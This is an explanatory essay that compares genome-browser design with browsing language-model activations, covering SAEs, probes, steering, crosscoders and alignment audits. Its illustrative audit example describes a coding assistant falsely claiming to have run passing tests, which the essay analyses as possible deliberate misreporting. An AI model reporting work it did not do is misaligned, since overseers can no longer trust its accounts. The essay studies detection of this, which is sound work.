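# Inspecting language model activations against parallel annotation tracks, as genome browsers do for DNA

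## What a genome browser shows and what an auditor of a language model looks at

A genome browser is a program that draws a stretch of DNA as a horizontal line and stacks beneath it, in rows, what different laboratories and programs have found there. Biologists use it to see whether the findings fit together. Researchers who inspect large language models have a similar problem. They can record the numbers a model computes for every word it reads or writes, and they have several methods for interpreting those numbers, all partial and fallible. A browser for language models would show these interpretations in rows over the text.

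### DNA, genes and annotations

DNA stores information in the order of four chemical units called bases: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T) (US National Human Genome Research Institute, NHGRI, *Talking Glossary*, 2022). The human genome is the whole sequence, roughly 3 billion bases long. A gene is a stretch of the genome that usually carries the information for making a protein, and humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes (NHGRI, *Gene*). To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and removes regions called introns from the copy. The regions that remain, called exons, form the finished molecule, messenger RNA (mRNA). The protein-coding part makes up about 1.5% of the genome (NHGRI, *Exome*), so a position chosen at random is almost always outside it.

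No two people have quite the same DNA, and researchers need an agreed version to refer to. NHGRI's *Human Genome Reference Sequence* describes it as an accepted representation that serves as a standard for comparison, and adds that it is not the sequence of any single person. Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments, from which software reconstructs the whole. The result is an assembly, and the one that a research community agrees to use is the reference assembly. It gives every base an address. In the notation of the UCSC Genome Browser, run by the University of California, Santa Cruz, chr7:155,799,529-155,812,871 is a stretch of some 13,000 bases on chromosome 7. (Addresses can change when a new version of the assembly comes out.)

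An annotation is a statement attached to such a stretch, for example "gene" or "this part also occurs in mice". The UCSC Genome Browser's history page compares annotation to adding word breaks and punctuation to THATTHATISISTHATTHATISNOTISNOT, which then reads "That that is, is. That that is not, is not." Genome annotations are less certain than the punctuation of an English sentence, which anyone can check. Many are predictions by computer programs, and some of these are wrong.

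*The UCSC Genome Browser database* (Haeussler, Zweig and colleagues, 2018) describes most annotations as small rectangles with a start and an end coordinate, or as graphs of density along the sequence. A track is one row of the display. It contains annotations of one kind, from one source and method, and has its own name, description and settings.

### One screen from top to bottom

The UCSC Genome Browser's introductory tutorial, *The Basics*, opens at BRAF, a gene on chromosome 7 that matters in cancer. A menu bar runs across the top of the page, above a search box that accepts a gene name, a genomic position or a pasted DNA sequence. Below the search box is a drawing of the whole chromosome, with a red box marking the part in view. Next is a ruler showing the coordinates, and everything below it is aligned to it.

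The top rows of data are the gene tracks. Thick boxes mark exons, thin lines mark the introns between them, and arrowheads on the lines show the direction in which the cell reads the gene. A gene may take up several rows, because cells can splice its RNA in more than one way. Lower rows show variants (places where people's DNA differs), expression (how active the gene is in various tissues), regulation (stretches that help switch genes on and off) and conservation (how similar the sequence is to that of other species). A stretch that has hardly changed over millions of years probably does something useful. Menus at the bottom of the page let the reader hide or expand each track, and clicking any item opens a page with its details.

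The important direction on this screen is vertical, because a line down through the rows crosses what many different methods have found at one place. *The Human Genome Browser at UCSC* (Kent, Sugnet and colleagues, 2002) gives an example from a well-studied group of genes. One row showed ESTs, which are short sequenced pieces of mRNA and therefore evidence that a cell has copied the DNA there. Some of them fell between the genes HOXA1 and HOXA2, where the track of known genes was empty. Neither row is remarkable alone, but together they indicate that an unrecorded gene may lie there.

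### From a worm database to the human genome

The layout is older than the human genome sequence. In 1989 Jean Thierry-Mieg and Richard Durbin started ACEDB, a database with graphical displays for the genome project of the roundworm *C. elegans*, according to the Sanger Institute's *AceDB* page. It included a sequence annotation display. *Scriptable Access to the Caenorhabditis elegans Genome Sequence and Other ACEDB Databases* (1998) reports that some groups gave ACEDB up partly because its hard-coded graphics were difficult to adapt. The UCSC browser also began with the worm, as a small program that Jim Kent wrote as a graduate student to draw how a predicted gene is spliced. He later added rows for mRNA and for similarity to a related worm.

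Moving to human DNA required an assembled sequence. When David Haussler at UCSC first tried to find human genes by computer, the sequence was still in pieces, and finding genes was nearly impossible because the average piece was much shorter than the average gene. Kent then wrote an assembly program in four weeks, and on 7 July 2000 the group put the assembled draft online with a prototype of the browser. Ensembl, a European project that started before there was any human assembly, had the same problem and at first looked only for exons. It switched to the UCSC assemblies soon after they appeared.

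By 2002 the UCSC browser had 31 tracks. The UCSC group computed half of them from public data, and collaborators around the world supplied the rest. Kent and colleagues counted over 50,000 hits per working day from more than 3,000 users. The 2026 update of *The UCSC Genome Browser database* (Casper, Speir and colleagues, 2025) reports displays for over 28,000 assemblies, and *Ensembl 2026* (Yates, Austine-Orimoloye and colleagues, 2025) reports 37,546 genomes for Ensembl. But most UCSC users work with two human assemblies, from 2009 and 2013. A more complete one from 2022 gets less use because it has far fewer annotations.

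### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose that a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program and run its tests, and that the assistant finishes with this sentence:

> I ran the tests and they all passed.

Suppose also that the command log contains no test run. The sentence is then false, and an auditor would want to know how the model came to write it.

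A typical model splits the sentence into nine tokens, the eight words and the full stop. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts each token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In a model with 40 layers and 4,000 numbers per vector, the sentence produces 360 activations, or 1.44 million numbers.

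Language models are usually designed so that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "ran" can therefore reflect the user's request and the work so far, but not "passed", which the model has not yet written. If an auditor finds a sign of dishonesty at "ran", it must come from what preceded the claim, whereas a sign at the full stop might only be a reaction to the finished sentence.

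### Features, probes and steering

Single numbers in an activation seldom mean anything that a person could name. Researchers have had more success with directions, that is, with particular combinations of all the numbers. A feature is a direction that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a language, a city or talk of software tests. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum:

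*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction from a large dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that direction in this activation. Training pushes the SAE to reproduce *x* accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The dictionary might hold 65,000 directions, of which perhaps 50 are active at any one token.

The SAE doesn't name its features, so someone has to read the passages where each feature is strongest and write a label for it. Researchers often give that job to another language model. A label like "software testing" is an annotation in the same sense as "gene", because both are claims that rest on a method and may be wrong.

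With a probe the work runs in the other direction, because the researcher chooses the property in advance. To build a probe for dishonesty, one collects activations from honest and dishonest statements and fits a vector of weights *w* and an offset *c*, so that

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *c*)

comes out near 1 for the dishonest cases and near 0 for the honest ones. The function σ merely squeezes any number into that range. A score of 0.9 at "passed" would mean that the activation resembles those in the dishonest pile. It would not settle why. If most of the dishonest examples were about spies and most of the honest ones about cookery, the probe may have picked up the subject matter, and its scores on a report about software would be worth little. A newer kind of tool, the activation verbalizer, is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. Its output is easier to read than a score,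 and correspondingly easier to believe when it is wrong.

All of these methods only read activations, so they show at most that some information is present. Steering changes the activations. The researcher replaces *x* with *x* + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen direction and α sets the size of the push, and lets the model continue generating text. If a push along the supposed dishonesty direction produces more invented test runs, and a push the opposite way produces admissions that no tests were run, the direction probably has something to do with the behaviour. A large enough push in almost any direction will garble the text, so the comparison needs control directions. Geneticists similarly disable a gene to find out what it does.

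### The audit

An alignment audit investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. The auditors, who may be people or AI agents, question the model, set it staged tasks, read the transcripts and, where they have access, search the training data and examine activations. The false report about the tests could have several causes. The assistant may have lost track of what it had done over a long session. Training may have rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true. Or the model may have represented internally that no tests ran and written the opposite. An auditor can tell from the transcript and the log that the report is false, but not which of these explanations is right, and each needs a different fix.

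Laid out as a browser would do it, with readings invented for illustration, the evidence might look like this:

| Track | I | ran | the | tests | and | they | all | passed | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature "software testing" | – | weak | – | strong | – | weak | – | strong | – |
| Probe for dishonesty | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Behaviour, from the command log | false | false | false | false | false | false | false | false | false |

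The first row is a concept annotation, which labels what an activation represents. The last row is a behavioural annotation, which labels what the model did. Another row could hold data annotations, which link to the training documents behind the sentence. In this made-up case, the probe's reading is already high at "ran", before any claimed result appears in the sentence, which fits deliberate misreporting better than a lapse. One probe would be weak evidence for so serious a conclusion, which is the reason to have more rows.

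### The argument for a browser of activations

The proposal to carry the genome browser's design over to language models depends on three premises:

1. Genome browsers worked because they put independent evidence on one shared axis.
2. Activations have an axis that can do the same job.
3. Independent annotations for activations exist, or people can make them.

If all three hold, auditors who see activations and annotations in parallel rows should find problems they would otherwise miss and catch more of the errors in their own tools. This isn't certain, because a sound display can still be too crowded or too slow to use well.

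The history gives the first premise some support. Finding genes was nearly hopeless while the human sequence was in pieces, and Kent and colleagues write that the tracks are related "simply by all being synchronized to the same underlying sequence". But the same paper lists speed, stability and a consistent interface among the browser's distinguishing features, and the data were free. The browser's heavy traffic may owe as much to these advantages as to the shared axis, and page views are a poor measure of discovery. The word "independent" also needs qualifying because, as Haeussler and colleagues note, most annotations derive in some way from aligning sequences to the genome, so a fault in the assembly can affect many tracks at once.

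For the second premise, the obvious candidate is a token's position in a transcript, with the layer as a second coordinate. These coordinates are enough to line up the rows of the table above, but they are much less stable than the ones biologists have. An address on chromosome 7 refers to the same place in every laboratory for years, while the next transcript will contain different words and the next model will have different layers. How much this limits an auditor depends on whether they want to understand one conversation or accumulate knowledge about a model over many.

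The third premise is hard to satisfy because the labels, though plentiful, must be independent. Suppose one language model named the feature "software testing" after reading passages about tests, and another marked the sentence as being about tests after reading it. Their agreement tells us little about the activation, since both labels are based on the words. The command log is better evidence because it records what the assistant did, and it can be produced without interpreting an activation or trusting the assistant's own account.

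## A shared coordinate system for genomes and for activations

*The Human Genome Browser at UCSC* describes the display as a stack of "coregistered" tracks. Two tracks are coregistered when both give their positions in the same version of the same sequence. Nothing else connects them. The table of gene predictions contains no pointer to the table of similarities with the mouse, and when a reader opens a window, the browser queries each table separately. For bases 10,000 to 20,000 of chromosome 3, it asks for every item with

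start < 20,000 and end > 10,000

and draws whatever comes back. An item that begins before the window and ends inside it meets both conditions, as does one that covers the whole window.

A shared coordinate system makes new tracks easy to add. Relating 31 tracks to each other directly would take 465 mappings, one for every pair. With a common sequence, each contributor places a track once, and it can then be compared with the other 30 without further mapping. But all the tracks depend on the sequence staying the same. If a new assembly fills a gap near the start of a chromosome with 500 extra bases, every address beyond the gap rises by 500, although no gene has changed. A browser that mixed old and new addresses would draw a plausible picture with some rows slightly out of place and show no error message.

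### Moving annotations to a new assembly

This problem was routine in 2002, when UCSC released a new human assembly about every three months and a piece of sequence occasionally moved from one chromosome to another. The browser therefore had a "convert" button for jumping between the three latest versions. The program took the first, middle and last 1,000 bases of the current window and searched for each in the other assembly with BLAT, UCSC's fast sequence-search tool. It reported success if each piece matched exactly one place and the three kept their order. Otherwise it offered other ways to find the region. The program did not check the bases between the three samples, so it could miss a small change inside the window. For a feature with a known mRNA, it was often simplest to search for the mRNA instead of converting the coordinates.

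The convert button moved one reader's window. To move whole tracks, UCSC's liftOver program uses a stored alignment of the two assemblies, which is in effect a long list of matching blocks. Suppose a block begins at position 1,000,000 in the old assembly and at 1,000,500 in the new one. An exon at 1,002,000–1,002,150 in the old assembly starts 2,000 bases into the block, so its new position is 1,002,500–1,002,650. If an item lies in sequence that the new assembly lacks, no block covers it and liftOver drops it.

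QuickLift, which Casper and colleagues introduce in the 2026 update, does the same while the user browses. The user chooses a destination assembly and ticks a box. The browser then redraws the tracks on that assembly, with vertical bars wherever the two assemblies differ, even by a single base. QuickLift works only between assemblies that already have a liftOver alignment, but UCSC will make new alignments on request.

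UCSC built QuickLift because most users have stayed on the two older human assemblies, which have orders of magnitude more tracks than any other. UCSC gives these assemblies the most attention because most users use them, and users presumably stay for the tracks. Developers replace language models far more often than geneticists replace the human reference, so the same problem will probably be worse for people who label activations.

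### Token position in a fixed transcript

A saved transcript is the closest equivalent to a chromosome for a language model. Its text is fixed, so anyone with the model can run the transcript through it again and recompute the activation at every token. Features, probe scores, log entries and human comments then line up by token number, as they did for the false test report.

The recomputed activations match the original ones only if the software does the arithmetic the same way. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested this on Pythia-70M, a small open model, using the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to any layer to show which next token that layer favours. Compressing the weights to 8-bit numbers left the top prediction at the last layer unchanged at only 52% of positions with one compression method and 71% with another. With 16-bit storage and 32-bit arithmetic,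 no top prediction changed. A transcript used as a reference therefore needs to record the number format as well as the model version.

Sampling is a more serious obstacle. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its predicted probability, so the same prompt can give different text each time. One run might end with "I ran the tests and they all passed." and another with "All tests pass now." The fourth token is "tests" in the first sentence and "now" in the second, so averaging a probe's scores at token 4 over a hundred runs would mix unrelated words. Two answers to the same prompt may share hardly any phrases, whereas people's genomes agree at the great majority of positions, which is why geneticists can record each person's differences against one reference.

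An auditor can partly remedy this. All runs share the prompt, so the auditor can attach a statement about the whole set to the prompt's last token, such as "38 of 100 continuations reported tests that never ran". After the prompt, the auditor can align runs by events, such as the first command or the first claim about test results. Events give a coarser axis than tokens, and somebody has to find them first. A mistake in finding them displaces every row at once, much as a genome assembly error does.

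### Carrying an annotation from one tokenizer to another

Even a fixed text has different token numbers in different models, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Characters are the obvious common unit. Suppose that an assistant writes "All 1989 tests passed." and that the log records 1,898 tests. An annotator marks the number as contradicting the log. Counting characters from 0, the mark runs from 4 up to but not including 8. Two invented tokenizers cut the sentence as follows, with each space belonging to the token after it:

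| Characters | Text | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | All | token 1 | token 1 |
| 3–7 | (space)198 | token 2 | token 2 |
| 7–8 | 9 | token 2 | token 3 |
| 8–14 | (space)tests | token 3 | token 4 |
| 14–19 | (space)pass | token 4 | token 5 |
| 19–21 | ed | token 4 | token 6 |
| 21–22 | . | token 5 | token 7 |

Tokens inherit the mark if they match the genome browser's window query, start < 8 and end > 4. Under tokenizer A, only token 2, which covers characters 3–8, qualifies. Under tokenizer B, tokens 2 and 3 qualify. The token for "tests" starts at 8, so it doesn't qualify under either tokenizer.

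The mark now covers one activation in model A and two in model B, which makes a one-to-one comparison awkward. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, discuss the same number and keep only the last token of each matching group, here the "9". At "198" model B has not yet read the final digit, so its activation there can reflect the complete number only as a guess. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the last token represents the whole group, but this isn't guaranteed.

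Their algorithm walks through both token lists and compares the decoded text. Where two pieces differ, it extends the shorter one until the texts agree. In a test on 1,000 texts, it aligned 99.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for a second pair of models. Most of the failures were chats, and many contained curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. When the algorithm can't repair a mismatch, it returns only what it has aligned so far, so one unusual emoji near the start could leave most of a long transcript unaligned.

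It is safer to store marks as character positions and work out the tokens separately for each model, because converting a mark to tokens and back can widen it. If the annotator had marked only "198" (characters 4–7), tokenizer A would have extended the mark to its whole token, and converting that token back would give characters 3–8. Character positions also miss the special tokens that separate the turns of a chat, which differ between model families and which Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm skips. This omission matters because Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that such tokens play a part in several of the features that chat training adds to a model.

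### The grid of layers and positions

Adding the layer as a second coordinate gives a grid with one activation in each cell. Every feature or probe reading from one model then belongs to one cell, and a reader can see the layer where a piece of information first appears. Okada and colleagues draw this grid with the logit lens's top prediction in each cell. After "The capital of Japan is the city of", the top prediction in the fully trained Pythia-70M is "business" at layer 3, "capital" at layer 4 and "Tokyo" at layers 5 and 6. A behavioural annotation has no layer and applies to a whole column. The grid is hard to display for large models. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, while the similar grid in *PatchLens* (2026) fits 8 to 12 on a screen.

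Layer numbers mean little when comparing different models. Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of a DeepSeek model, both from around the middle of their networks. This convention is sensible, but two models may not perform the same computations at the same relative depth. Okada and colleagues warn that even within one model, logit-lens readings from intermediate layers can be brittle.

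### The index of an SAE feature

Each feature in an SAE has a number, under which researchers can record the feature's label, the passages where it is strongest, how often it is active, and what happens when somebody steers with it. Auditors who study different transcripts can pool their findings by feature number, which they can't do by token position. But feature 4,812 has no particular relation to feature 4,813, so a range of consecutive feature numbers has no meaning.

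Annotations filed under an SAE's feature numbers stay valid as long as everyone uses that same SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. Only the seed, which determines an SAE's random starting values, differed.

The order of an SAE's features doesn't affect what it computes, so matching features between SAEs by number would be pointless. Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing. They measured similarity by the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction *d* that it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes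 active. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

By this standard, the two SAEs, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. It was paired with a feature that responded to single characters inside longer words, with an alignment of only 0.10.

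Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, although their criterion was looser because it compared only decoder vectors. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and responded more to word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

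Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features' individual directions changed with the seed, but the region of activation space they spanned together stayed similar, much as different pairs of axes can be drawn on the same sheet of paper. For such features, an annotation attached to the region would carry over to a new run better than one attached to a feature number.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and treat consistency as achievable with better training. They report 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. This figure is an average cosine over all pairs, so it can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's share of features above a threshold. The two groups also differ on TopK SAEs themselves. Paulo and Belrose found them more dependent on the seed than an older type, while Song and colleagues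 found them far better at recovering known features from synthetic data (0.97 against 0.63). However, the dictionary in that experiment had exactly as many entries as there were true features, a number nobody knows for a language model. Either way, as Song and colleagues point out, researchers have to label each new SAE from scratch if features don't match between runs.

Dictionary size clearly affects how consistently features match across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an extreme case, an SAE with only 15 features, trained on sentences instead of tokens. On average, 93.3% of its features matched across five seeds, but 15 categories are too coarse for most audits.

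The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion to compare SAEs trained on small samples with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28% to 47%. The small-sample SAEs already reconstructed activations almost as well as the large-sample ones, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the catalogue of features would stay the same with more data.

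### Feature matching as a kind of liftOver

Pairing features by similarity is the nearest thing to liftOver that works on existing SAEs. It resembles the old advice to search for the mRNA and ignore the coordinates. Two stretches of DNA are the same if their letters match, but it isn't clear what should make two features the same. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish similarity of direction, of activity across texts, and of effect on the model's output. They prove that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together. If the later layers acted as a fixed linear map, the similarity of effect would equal the similarity of activity multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions after that map.

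One-to-one pairing also fails when a feature splits. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for software testing, and another has four features with the same direction, each active in a different quarter of the cases. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity between the original feature's activity and one part's activity is √(*m*ᵢ/*m*), where *m*ᵢ/*m* is the part's share of the total squared strength. If each part's share is a quarter, its similarity is √0.25 = 0.5, so all four would fall below a threshold of 0.7 on activity, although together they cover the original completely. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature is inactive wherever a more specific one is active. The method of Suvorikova and colleagues divides each feature's weight among several counterparts.

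Whether an annotation can be transferred from one SAE feature to another depends on how closely the two match. In examples from Ghosh and colleagues, a pair with an average cosine between 0.8 and 1.0 had nearly the same label in both SAEs (comparative adjectives and adverbs). In a pair between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

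Transferring experimental results between SAEs requires an even closer match. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a model, separately removed the matching feature from an SAE trained with a different seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. The models were vision encoders, which turn images into vectors, so the rates may differ for language models.

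The arithmetic behind the result should carry over, however. At the layer where the removal takes place, Li measures the disagreement as

error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rc*ρ

where *c* is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of activity, and *r* is the ratio of the two features' overall strengths. The limit is 0.25. For features of equal strength (*r* = 1), the product *c*ρ has to reach 0.875. A pair with *c* = 0.7, the customary threshold, fails even if the two are always active together, since 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. This cheap check disagreed with the full output test for at most 1.3% of pairs, so an auditor could use it to screen matches before transferring a finding about steering or removal.

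### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by training one dictionary for two models at once. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and reconstructs each with the same strengths but different directions:

*x*ᴬ ≈ *b*ᴬ + *f*₁*d*₁ᴬ + *f*₂*d*₂ᴬ + …

*x*ᴮ ≈ *b*ᴮ + *f*₁*d*₁ᴮ + *f*₂*d*₂ᴮ + …

Feature 1 has the same number and activity in both models by construction. If its direction in model B has a length near zero, the feature should belong to model A alone. Researchers use this to find what a round of training added to a model.

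The inference can be wrong. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using the original type of crosscoder, which penalises how strongly features activate and how long their directions are. This penalty can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even when the base model contains the concept. It can also cause the crosscoder to represent the concept in the base model with a different combination of features. Many of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model were artefacts of these two effects. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits how many features are active and does not penalise their size, largely avoided both.

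More distant models are harder to compare. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, with an ordinary dense model. The features did not separate clearly into shared and exclusive groups. Jiralerspong and Bricken set the groups in advance by reserving 5% of the dictionary for each model. They found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, and steering with these features changed the models' answers accordingly. In tests on synthetic data, the reserved sections recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones.

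In the same work, Jiralerspong and Bricken did something very like a lift. They started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They looked up the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving closer features more weight. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in a very similar way. No single feature closely resembled the original direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the crosscoder had transferred a direction that was not one of its own features.

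A large drawback of using a crosscoder in place of liftOver is that somebody has to label its features. The liftOver tool moves existing annotations, whereas a crosscoder creates a new catalogue with new feature numbers. Adding a third model requires another round of training.

### Training examples and training checkpoints

Training examples form a different kind of axis, because they exist before the model does. This axis can carry each document's source, date and quality rating, as well as which models trained on the document and when. It works especially well for the 16 Pythia models, which trained on the same data in the same order, so a given training step refers to the same documents in every model. Most developers publish neither their data nor its order. A vast number of documents also influence each sentence in a transcript, so positions in the transcript don't map one-to-one to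 positions in the training data. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on text it has just generated, the examples differ from run to run.

Training time is easier to use. Pythia's developers saved each model at 154 points in training, called checkpoints, and Okada and colleagues put a selection of them on a slider above their grid. Moving the slider changes the weights but keeps the prompt, layer and position fixed. For the prompt about Japan's capital, "Tokyo" first became Pythia-70M's top prediction at step 8,000. It lost the lead for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000 and had regained it by the end of training, at step 143,000. It led at 10 of the 38 checkpoints. An annotation such as "knows the capital of Japan" is therefore incomplete without a checkpoint. The same step also doesn't mark the same stage of development in different models. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction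 at step 72,000 in the 14-million-parameter model and at step 32,000 in the 160-million-parameter one, although both were trained on the same documents in the same order.

The logit lens tracks predicted words. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracks features over training. It used crosscoders trained on several checkpoints of one model, because separately trained SAEs would have had incompatible catalogues of features, and measured how much each feature contributed to correct grammar at each checkpoint. For a Pythia-1B feature that responds to "man", 52% of the total effect over three checkpoints fell at 1 billion training tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A crosscoder gives such a feature one ID number and one label for all three checkpoints, but a description of what the feature does also has to name the checkpoint.

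## Tracks as separate layers that outsiders can add

A coordinate system lets many groups annotate the same sequence, but someone still has to turn each group's results into a track on the screen. *The Human Genome Browser at UCSC* explains that UCSC made this easier by keeping tracks largely independent of each other in both the interface and the code. A reader can open, collapse or hide one track without affecting the rest, and a programmer can add a track without rewriting the others. A small program called autoSql automated much of the routine programming. It took a single description of a data type and generated the command that creates the database table and the C code that loads and saves the records.

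New tracks therefore took little work to add, so UCSC could ask other groups for data. Outside groups, including the French sequencing centre Genoscope and the company Affymetrix, supplied half of the tracks in 2002. Contributors didn't need to know anything about graphics. Nowogrodzki (2019) recounts in *Nature* that Adam Siepel, a graduate student working on algorithms for evolutionary genomics, happened to sit next to the browser's engineers, who helped him publish his results as a track.

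Two tracks produced by separate software can still rest on the same evidence. UCSC produced its spliced EST track by filtering its EST track, so any wrongly placed sequence that passed the filter appeared in both.

### Custom tracks and track hubs

Since August 2001, users have been able to upload their own annotations, called custom tracks. A custom track can be as short as one line of text. In an example from *The UCSC SARS-CoV-2 Genome Browser*, typing "NC_045512v2 509 515 binding-site" draws a labelled box at bases 510 to 515 of the coronavirus genome. The typed start is one lower because positions start at 0 in the file format and at 1 on screen. A format for tokens would also have to specify whether positions start at 0 or 1. Uploaded tracks are private, and UCSC deletes them 48 hours after their last use (originally 8 hours) unless the user saves them.

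Custom tracks offered few ways to organise a large collection, so many research groups ran their own copies of the whole browser. These copies needed maintenance, and few outsiders saw them. In 2011, UCSC introduced track hubs as an alternative. Raney, Dreszer and colleagues (2013), in *Track data hubs enable visualization of user-defined genome-wide annotations*, describe a hub as a set of files on the contributor's web server. One text file names the collection, another lists the assemblies it covers, and a third gives the display settings for each track. The data files are compressed and indexed. When a reader opens a window, UCSC fetches only the data for that window and keeps a copy for later. The hub's tracks appear in the same image as UCSC's own and have the same controls. Setting up a hub typically takes a day or two.

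Anyone can share a hub by passing on its address. UCSC also keeps a public list of hubs, for which it requires documentation and checks quality, according to Rosenbloom, Armstrong and colleagues (2014). About 60 groups were on the list by late 2018. Casper and colleagues report that UCSC now offers each user 10 to 20 GB of storage because some researchers still struggled to find a suitable web server. They also mention an unsolved privacy problem: all of UCSC's tools for displaying user data send it to UCSC, which can break US health-privacy law. A laboratory can avoid this by installing its own copy of the browser, and a company with confidential transcripts or an unreleased model would probably have to do the same.

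Making tracks easy to add creates a new difficulty, because a screen has room for only a few. *Dynamix* selects informative tracks automatically because people find it hard to view more than a couple of dozen at once. The browser at Washington University in St. Louis hides the tracks of a newly loaded hub by default, since there may be hundreds, according to its guide, *Use the Browser*. The problem is much worse for language models. An SAE with 65,000 features could supply 65,000 tracks, so a browser for activations would have to hide almost all of them at first and provide a good search box.

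### Display modes and provenance

UCSC lets readers choose how much height each visible track gets. In dense mode, all items share one line. Squish draws them as thin lines, pack draws them at normal height with several in a row where they fit, and full gives every item its own line. UCSC's introductory tutorial recommends pack for most data. They can also duplicate a track and show it in two modes at once. For a long transcript, a dense row of behavioural labels would show where an annotator marked anything, and a full copy below it would show what each label was.

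The UCSC *Genome Browser User Guide* describes a details page for each item in a track and a description page that covers the methods, data sources and credits for the whole track. UCSC also publishes the commands it used to build its own tracks. Readers need this information because the browser, in the guide's words, "does not draw conclusions". In 2002, for example, an mRNA had to match the genome at 98% of its bases to enter the known-genes track and at 96% to enter the general mRNA track, while ESTs had to match at 93%. An empty stretch in the known-genes track could therefore mean either that there was no gene or that the evidence fell just below the cutoff.

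Users can save a view as a session, which stores the selected tracks and their settings, and send a colleague the link. They can also use the Table Browser to export the data as text, filter tracks, and intersect them or subtract one from another. They can then display the result as a new custom track. These tools let someone who notices a pattern in one window check for it across the genome.

### Retrieving one window quickly

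Comparing rows is tedious if every scroll takes several seconds. The window query tests both the start and the end of each item. An index sorted by start position finds the items that begin before the window ends, but these include everything to the left of the window. An index sorted by end position likewise includes everything to the right, so the database generally had to scan the index for half a chromosome. With 4.2 million ESTs, responses still typically took less than five seconds, but they slowed as UCSC added data, and UCSC needed a better method for the large mouse tables.

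The group adopted a scheme that Lincoln Stein and Richard Durbin had suggested. It divides each chromosome into bins of five sizes, with eight bins of one size fitting into each bin of the next size up. The sizes are powers of two, so "128 kb" means 131,072 bases. When UCSC loads a track, it puts each item into the smallest bin that contains all of it.

The window chr7:155,799,529-155,812,871 lies in bin 1,774. Dividing either end by 131,072 and dropping the remainder gives 1,188, which is added to 586, the number of the first of the smallest bins. Dividing 1,188 by 8 repeatedly, dropping the remainder each time, gives the window's place at the other levels as 148, 18, 2 and 0.

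| Bin size | Bin numbers | Bin containing the window |
|---|---|---|
| 512 Mb | 1 | 1 |
| 64 Mb | 2–9 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 8 Mb | 10–73 | 10 + 18 = 28 |
| 1 Mb | 74–585 | 74 + 148 = 222 |
| 128 kb | 586–4,681 | 586 + 1,188 = 1,774 |

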